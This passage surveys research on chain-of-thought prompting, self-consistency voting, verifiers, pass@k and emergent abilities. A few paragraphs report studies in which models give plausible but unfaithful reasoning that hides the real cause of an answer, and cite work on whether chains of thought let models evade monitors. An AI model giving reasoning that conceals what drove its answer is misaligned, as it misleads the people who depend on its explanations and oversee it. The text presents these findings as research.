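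This explains why a row of dots did not help. A dot carries no result for the next step to use. The dots were a weak test, though, because there were fewer of them than tokens in a full chain and nobody had trained the model to use them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman later showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small Transformers can learn to use meaningless dots to solve some problems they cannot solve without them. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, and learning to use them took specially designed training data.

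Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small Transformers from scratch. One task was equivalent to the five cups problem. Models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions, while models with a chain learned the task well. Another task was to square a number repeatedly and take the remainder after dividing by a prime, which a one-layer model could do with a chain.

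Training on chains of thought also gives a model more to learn from, because every intermediate result is an extra training label. To separate this benefit from that of the extra computation, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without getting them back as input. On tasks that are hard to do in parallel, the models with a chain of thought did much better than those without one, especially when the models had few layers.

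Some of the theorems' separations depend on unproved conjectures that nearly everyone in the field believes, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the cup problem. Merrill and Sabharwal assume slightly non-standard attention and normalisation for their positive results, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

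The theoretical limits apply to inputs that grow without bound, while GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. No theorem rules out solving an eight-step problem within about a hundred layers. Serial computation convincingly explains why chains help with long calculations, but it may be only part of the reason they help with short word problems.

### Joining facts that seldom occur together

Another explanation is that writing out intermediate steps lets a model combine facts that rarely appear together in its training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. A page on France names the capital and a page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France's capital with the climate directly. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen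 often instead of one it has rarely seen.

In general, suppose that A and C seldom appear together but each often appears with B, and that A tells us nothing more about C once we know B. Then

P(C given A) = Σ P(C given B) × P(B given A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Sampling a value for B and then predicting C is a way of estimating this sum.

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 variables, each 0 or 1, linked by random influences. Each training sample showed only a small neighbourhood of linked variables. They kept the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs from appearing in the same sample, then had a small Transformer estimate the probability of one given the other.

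The model's estimates were significantly better when it generated other variables first, but generating irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage nearly disappeared when the training samples contained almost all the variables, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. When two related variables had appeared together in training, the model's direct estimates were almost perfect, so it did not need intermediate steps.

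A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs held out, needed over three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction as a model trained on local data did with a chain of thought.

Prystawski and colleagues consider their results most relevant to zero-shot prompts, where the model has no example of reasoning to follow. Their artificial world contains only variables with values and no abstract principles, so it leaves out much of what people mean by reasoning.

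### Whether the answer follows from the chain

In both explanations, the model uses the steps it has written. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether the model is really reasoning. Several later findings seem to be evidence that it is not.

Some demonstrations with wrong reasoning work nearly as well as correct ones, according to two 2022 studies mentioned by Li and colleagues. In one of them, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues found that prompts with invalid steps kept 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. The steps' relevance to the question and sensible order mattered more than their validity.

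As with the earlier finding that random labels do little harm, the demonstrations may show the model what kind of text to write without teaching it how to reason. The models in the experiment still wrote coherent chains of their own. The result concerns how a model uses the reasoning in its prompt, and leaves open whether its answer depends on the reasoning it writes itself.

A chain can also omit the real cause of an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 BIG-Bench tasks. The models almost never mentioned the pattern in their chains, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

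That is strong evidence against treating a chain as a full explanation. It is weaker evidence that the chain has no effect on the answer, because the bias may have influenced the steps, which may then have led to the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues similarly distinguish, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), between chains that rationalise an answer the model could have produced without them and chains that carry out a calculation the model cannot do in one pass. On a hard enough problem, the model has to write the intermediate results somewhere in the text. Choosing (A) needs no intermediate results, so the text may show no sign of the bias.

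In 2025, researchers also disputed whether chains of thought work outside the training distribution. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained very small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. The models failed when the transformations, string lengths or format differed even moderately from the training data, though they often still wrote fluent steps. Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage". Their results agree with de Wynter's finding that accuracy fell more steeply on unfamiliar inputs when prompts asked for written reasoning.

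One objection is that tiny models trained on one kind of string have little to generalise from. Earlier experiments with larger models had more mixed results. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size. Wei and colleagues prompted models with two-word examples of the last-letter task and tested them on four-word names. Ordinary prompting scored zero. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored 0.2% at 8 billion parameters, 13.4% at 62 billion and 63.0% at 540 billion, well below its nearly perfect score on two-word names. Chains of thought can therefore help models apply a procedure to longer problems than those in the examples, though imperfectly, and larger models do this better.

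The other prominent paper in this dispute was *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. One model could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, and Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen few river-crossing examples in training. Lawsen replied that some of the larger river crossings had no solution, and that the longest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. These objections undermine the evidence of a total collapse but do not explain the failure on the short river crossing.

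### Where chains help

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

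Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They also tested planning a solution separately from carrying it out, and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly with the second step. Ordinary software given the same plan outperformed the model at that step.

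This pattern had been visible from the start. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, chains raised the largest PaLM's score on CommonsenseQA by less than 2 points and lowered text-davinci-002's by 6. The pattern also fits the serial account, since following a calculation means keeping track of intermediate results. It fits the other account less well, because many factual questions require joining facts from different places. One possible reply is that large models have seen so much text that most of the facts in a benchmark question have appeared together in it.

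An average near zero can also hide gains on particular tasks. With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, which often requires recalling whether a player and a competition belong to the same sport. The meta-analysis also mostly covers models that had to be prompted to reason, and models soon began to reason without being prompted.

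### Models trained to reason

OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 with its weights and a description of its training in January 2025. In the reinforcement learning used to train such models, the model writes many chains of thought for a problem whose answer is known. The training software rewards the chains that end in the right answer and adjusts the weights to make similar chains more likely, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand.

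DeepSeek first tried this on a pre-trained model without showing it any worked solutions beforehand. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

Some models write out their reasoning steps without being asked. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes these chains as containing hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, normally enclosed in special tags before the final answer. By 2026, researchers were also trying to reduce unnecessary reasoning. The paper's method finds points where a model keeps reasoning when it could already answer, and trains it to prefer shorter continuations that are still correct.

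Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that the chain is a complete account of how the model reached them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and R1 in 39%. Neither model is current. The hints also made it easy to answer without reasoning, so the reply to the experiment with option (A) applies here too.

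Small models can learn this kind of reasoning through distillation, which means fine-tuning them on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to fine-tune models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much more general model not trained to reason this way. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

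### Does it take 100 billion parameters?

Models do not always need about 100 billion parameters to use chains of thought. The distilled models use them with fewer, and so do the small Transformers that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, though on simpler tasks.

The claim was too strong even for the prompted models of 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the sports questions from 55.1% to 75.2%. Wei and colleagues give a lower threshold in an appendix than in their main text, writing that chains of thought hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

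Some small models may also have written better chains than their scores suggest. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, solved 19.1% of MAWPS problems with chains and 16.6% without them. When Wei and colleagues redid the arithmetic in the same chains with a calculator, the score rose to 42.7%, so many of UL2's wrong answers came from arithmetic errors.

Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned its models on different data, so the models differ in more than size, as they did in the study of reversed labels. Three PaLM models are also too few to locate a threshold between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

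A narrower claim still holds for models of that period that had no special training in reasoning. The larger ones gained far more from a few worked examples, and most of the smallest gained nothing on hard word problems. Whether that makes chain-of-thought prompting an emergent ability depends on whether the definition covers prompting methods. Distillation does not contradict the narrower claim, because the small models learned from solutions written by a 671-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek's smallest one had already been trained heavily on mathematics. It is now hard to test how large a model must be to learn step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text alone, since text collected from the web includes many worked solutions written by other models.

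## Self-consistency

The main chain-of-thought experiments used greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most probable token at every step. This yields a single answer with nothing to check it against. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced it with a vote:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked solutions, as before.
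2. Sample several chains of thought for the same question.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain and return the most common one.

The chains differ because the software draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. Values in between shift probability toward the more likely tokens. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.

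In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, the largest PaLM model calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the second stop. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

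### The vote as a sum over chains

A model can reach the same answer through many chains, so the answer's total probability is a sum:

P(answer given question) = Σ P(chain given question) × P(answer given chain and question)

The sum runs over every chain the model could write, which is far too many to list. Sampling estimates it. If 12 of 40 sampled chains end in 25, the estimated probability of 25 is 30%. (At temperatures other than 1, this is the probability after the temperature adjustment.)

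Suppose the chain leading to 40 has a probability of 0.3, the two chains leading to 25 have 0.2 each, and the rest lead to scattered wrong answers. The most probable answer is 25, with a total probability of 0.4, even though the most probable single chain gives 40. Greedy decoding can miss even that chain, because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely continuations.

More probable chains already have more influence on the vote because they turn up more often in the sample, so weighting votes by probability would count it twice. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's answers on GSM8K by the full probability of each chain, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. Weighting by the average probability per token gave 74.1%, because these averages hardly differed between chains.

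### When more votes help

Take a question with two possible answers, where each sample has a 0.6 chance of being right. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If the chance is 0.4 instead, the vote is right with probability 0.317, which is worse than a single sample. The gap between the two cases grows as the vote includes more samples.

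| Number of votes | Each sample right with probability 0.6 | Each sample right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With many samples, the vote is almost certain to return the model's most common answer, right or wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for a contest between a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. If there are two possible answers, and a single sample has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, then a single sample scores 54% overall, a vote of five 57% and a very large vote 70%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the score stays at 50% however many samples are used, because the gains on one kind cancel the losses on the other.

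When more than two answers are possible, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. On a problem whose answer could be any number, 30% of the votes is enough if each wrong answer gets fewer. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that correct reasoning chains tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones, because there are many ways to go wrong.

Voting also makes improvement look steeper. If a better model raises the chance of answering a question correctly from 0.4 to 0.6, a majority vote over 101 samples goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. A graph of scores against model size can therefore bend more sharply with voting than with single samples.

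### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues used the same prompts as the chain-of-thought paper, sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. (The greedy scores differ slightly from those in the earlier paper.)

| Model | Parameters | One greedy chain | Vote of 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
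| LaMDA | 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 |
| code-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 14.6 | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models gain more. Larger models did gain more percentage points, but UL2's score rose by 78% and PaLM's by only 32%, so the smallest model gained the most proportionally. Size is not the only factor, since the two OpenAI models are listed at the same size but gained very different amounts. Within the LaMDA family, voting helped at every size but less for the smaller models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to abilities such as arithmetic that appear only at sufficient scale. A simpler explanation may be that voting selects the most common answer, and a small model's most common answer is more often wrong.

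Voting cannot give a model an ability it lacks altogether. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with either one chain or 40.

Gains were smaller outside mathematics. PaLM improved by 6.3 points on StrategyQA and by 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. On some tasks, a single chain of thought did worse than a direct answer, but a vote over several chains did better than both. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote. The direct answers were not put to a vote, so part of the difference between 85.8% and 88.4% may come from the extra samples.

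Other ways of using the same number of samples did worse:

- Sample-and-rank draws several chains and keeps the one with the highest probability. It improved code-davinci-001 much less than voting did.
- Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the best finished one. With ten beams, UL2 scored 16.1% on the algebra questions in AQuA, compared with 25.3% for a vote of ten. On MultiArith the difference was only a point.
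- Shuffling the order of the demonstrations 40 times and voting over the greedy answers raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for sampling.

In the beam search experiments, random sampling also made single answers less accurate. One random sample from UL2 scored 19.7% on AQuA, against 23.6% for greedy decoding, so voting had to make up this difference before it could improve on greedy decoding. Voting over beam search outputs worked less well than voting over random samples because beam search produces very similar texts.

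### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The share of chains that agree with the winning answer gives a rough estimate of how reliable that answer is. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated strongly with accuracy. A model that is guessing usually gives scattered answers, so low agreement suggests that the answer may be wrong. High agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that misreads a question the same way every time will also give consistent answers.

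Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found many such cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama was more accurate on the questions where its samples agreed least.

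In the paper's main result, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A voted score of 36.9% means that Qwen's most common answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions. A large vote pushes the chance of a right answer on all of these towards zero, but Qwen would probably have got most of them wrong without voting.

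Agreement among samples still helped reduce the number needed. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer when at least 75% of eight samples agreed on it, and using all 64 samples otherwise. For Qwen, this gave almost exactly the same accuracy as the full vote with 37% fewer samples.

### Verifiers and pass@k

A vote selects the right answer only if it is the most common one, but a verifier, a model trained to judge solutions, can select an answer that appeared only once. Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier for GSM8K by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was right, and training a second model to predict the label. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter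 model that made a single attempt.

When a verifier chose the solution, accuracy rose until there were about 400 to choose from and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a majority vote among the verifier's top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best results came from using the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

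Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k samples is right, so it measures what a perfect verifier could achieve. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, a model for writing programs, because unit tests can check a program automatically. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.4 and k = 5 this is 0.92, while a vote of five between two answers is right with probability 0.32. In practice p is unknown. Putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones and use

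pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Drawing more samples can raise pass@k much more than it raises the accuracy of voting. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or from a model that scored the solutions rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

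Pass@k can exaggerate a model's ability when only the final answer is checked. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000 samples. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses at a small whole number, which are much less likely to pass a proof checker or unit tests. But the example also shows that an ability that appears over thousands of attempts per question can look absent with only one, which is why some researchers use pass rates to forecast abilities.

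The best temperature also depends on the goal. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for one sample and 0.8 for 100. More variety helps pass@k because only one sample has to be correct. It can harm a vote if it lowers the probability of the right answer enough for another answer to overtake it.

### Answers that do not match

Counting votes requires a way to check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice letters and fairly easy for numbers, if 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. It is harder for essays and programs, because two good essays or two working programs are almost never identical. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested extending it with a measure of whether two texts agree or contradict each other.

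Later methods combine the chains in other ways. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) runs several chains separately, then writes one answer by averaging the chains' scores for each possible next token. In *HeavySkill* (2026), the model writes several solutions in parallel, then reasons about them before answering. This often does better than voting, even on science and mathematics questions, where voting is possible.

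### Cost and early stopping

Voting over 40 chains generates about 40 times as much text as using a single chain. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with five or ten chains, which gave most of the benefit in their experiments. The extra text matters more for models trained to reason, because their chains are much longer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that raising the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 68% to 82% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition took 511 extra chains per question and about 100 million extra tokens.

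One way to save samples is to stop once the remaining votes cannot change the winner, such as when the first 21 of 40 planned votes agree. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes among several AI agents. Other rules accept a small risk of error to stop sooner. For example, *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of whether the current leader is really the model's most common answer, and *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) estimates before sampling how many samples a question needs.

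None of these rules can correct the vote on a question where the model's most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that changing the number of samples changes only how much the vote's result varies.

### Weighting the votes

A more ambitious method gives some chains more influence than others. Fu and colleagues measure a chain's confidence from the probabilities of its tokens. Confidence is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. One version averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, since errors near the end of a chain often lead to a wrong answer. Each answer's score is the total confidence of the chains that reach it.

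They also tried discarding the least confident chains before the vote. The table gives percentages for votes among all 512 chains and for weighted votes among the most confident tenth. DeepSeek-8B is a small model distilled from R1, GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI, and HMMT is another student mathematics contest.

| Model and contest | One chain | Plain vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
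| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Discarding chains greatly improved DeepSeek-8B's accuracy, made no difference to Qwen3-32B's on AIME, and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's on HMMT, where the model was confident in some wrong answers. Each contest has only 30 questions, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one question. The token savings are more consistent than the accuracy gains. When Fu and colleagues stopped chains whose confidence fell too low, and stopped sampling once the answers largely agreed, GPT-OSS-120B needed 85% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 and scored about the same as with the full vote.

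Weighting chains by confidence without discarding any seems to achieve very little. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven confidence-weighted methods with a plain vote of eight chains, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' main comparison, weighting all 512 chains by their average confidence never changed a score by more than 0.4 points. Their gains came from discarding chains, which Althoubi did not test.

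### Models trained to reason

The first two columns of the table show that voting still helps models trained to reason, with gains of between 5 and 14 points on these contests. On easier tests there is less left to gain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that a vote among 15 answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, at about 15 times the cost. The paper presents this as a poor return, and for most uses it is, though the vote removed four fifths of the remaining errors.

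Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning chain, with the same weights in both modes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. This ought to make voting less effective, because wrong answers that match can win the vote.

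Reasoning also had an opposing effect, as it left fewer questions on which matching errors could decide the vote. With reasoning on, the share of questions that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Across all eight models, voting over eight answers on MATH-500 gained 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 for those that did not, but it removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

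A better way of choosing among the samples can help only when at least one of them is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition questions and drew 16 samples for each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. In more than half the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the samples had the right answer.

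Ma and Zhang next looked for evidence that would justify overruling the vote. Sampling eight more chains from the same model almost never changed the result, but having it write eight programs and running them worked better. When at least six programs agreed on a different answer, switching to it raised accuracy by 2.6 points and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A more accurate model could also correct a weaker one's vote, but combining the two was never clearly better than using the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model had only eight samples and the weaker one had 16.

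## What makes an ability emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its list of emergent abilities includes three-digit addition, exam questions, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes this definition as the most common in academic work. Other researchers use the word differently, so an ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another.

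| Sense of "emergent" | Test | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in kind | More of the same thing produces a new kind of behaviour | A judgement about what counts as a new kind |
| 2022 definition | Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | Scores from models of several sizes |
| Sharp | Performance climbs steeply over a narrow range of sizes | Models closely spaced in size |
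| Unpredictable | Smaller models gave no warning of it | A forecast made beforehand |
| Not trained for | Developers did not set out to teach it, or the training data did not contain it | The developers' aims, or a search of the data |
| Simpler mechanism | A compact mechanism inside the network explains the behaviour | Experiments on the network's internal states |

A later definition replaces model size with training loss.

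### Differences of degree and of kind

The idea of emergence comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of particles from those laws. One example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, and all those made by living things spiral the same way. The same laws govern all these molecules, but only the larger ones have a lasting handedness.

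The flipping slows down step by step along this series, so a difference in kind can arise gradually. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied this idea to machine learning, defining emergence as any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase and reserving "phase transition" for sharp changes. A nuclear reaction is emergent by this definition because a small amount of uranium does nothing special, while a large amount packed densely enough starts the reaction. Specialised trades are also emergent because they needed large populations, although they developed slowly.

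McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review covering many sciences, similarly treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The parts of a language model, though, are presumably its individual artificial neurons, and no neuron can, for example, add three-digit numbers, so every ability of every model would count as emergent under this definition. Wei and colleagues' definition is narrower because it compares a large model with a small one, which is not a part of the large one.

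### The evidence from 2022

The best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Accuracy was about 1% or less in models of up to roughly 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted this steep rise with the smooth fall in loss. They compared the contrast to weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

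On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance on average. The largest models in the three families, with 70 to 280 billion parameters, did much better, and the largest Gopher scored 60%.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one demonstration, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause and recommended trying a model that processes text in both directions. But PaLM, which also processes text from left to right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute. So beating chance did not require a new design, though one might have worked at a smaller size.

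All these results come from a few widely spaced models. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, argue that there are too few data points to call the increases sharp, and that intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth transition. The model sizes in the 2022 paper support the first claim. Gopher's second-largest model had 7.1 billion parameters and its largest 280 billion, a factor of 39. For addition, a steady climb from 8% to 80% between the two largest GPT-3 models would mean gaining about 19 percentage points with each doubling in size, which is fast but not a jump from nothing. Nobody can tell from two points whether the real curve was steady.

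Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They counted a task as emergent if performance stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Because "near chance" is a matter of judgement, they labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed.

| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | Simple arithmetic, understanding dates, counting objects |
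| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, StrategyQA |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | Odd one out, logic grid puzzles, guessing films from emoji |
| No model better than chance | 45 | Multi-step arithmetic, sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | Tasks with too few examples, or where scores did not rise with scale |

About a third of the tasks were emergent, with no clear trend in which kinds were. Analogical reasoning was one of the tags with the highest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic had a relatively low share. Arithmetic appears in every part of the table, including "other", which lists a task called "arithmetic" that emerged at 1 billion parameters. The lists therefore classify tests more than abilities. Rogers and Luccioni similarly complain that researchers often treat a dataset and the skill it is supposed to measure as the same thing.

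### Prompting methods as emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues also count a prompting or fine-tuning method as an emergent ability if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The model size at which these methods begin to help varies widely. Fine-tuning a model to use a scratchpad for eight-digit addition began to help at 40 million parameters, while adding explanations to the demonstrations didn't help until 280 billion. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and improved performance only at 68 billion.

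In these cases, the emergent property is the gain in score from using the method, and that gain depends on the task. The list gives chain-of-thought prompting a threshold of 68 billion parameters for LaMDA on mathematical word problems, but the method also helped the 8-billion-parameter PaLM with sports questions. Self-consistency has the same listed threshold, also for LaMDA. However, Wang and colleagues found that voting helped LaMDA at every size, though less at the smaller ones, so self-consistency probably should not be on the list under the definition.

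### Sharpness and unpredictability

Researchers often mention sharpness and unpredictability together, but each can occur without the other. A nuclear chain reaction starts abruptly at a critical mass, but physicists can calculate that mass. Conversely, a skill could improve gradually from a starting point that nobody foresaw.

Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating those models' performance. This follows if flat benchmark scores are the only data available, but other measurements of the same models might have made the abilities predictable. Unpredictability depends on who is forecasting and what they have measured, so an ability might stop being emergent in this sense when someone finds a better forecasting method.

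According to Rogers and Luccioni, Wei argued in 2023 that even if intermediate models would make the curves smooth, some results would still be much easier to predict than others, since developers can forecast some from models trained with a thousandth of the compute but cannot forecast others from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni reply that this comparison is unfair. The successful forecast was for GPT-4, whose developers knew in advance which test they wanted to predict and had designed their training to make it predictable, while the failures were on BIG-Bench tasks that nobody had planned for.

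Sharpness has a different weakness. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that it often comes from the choice of metric.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

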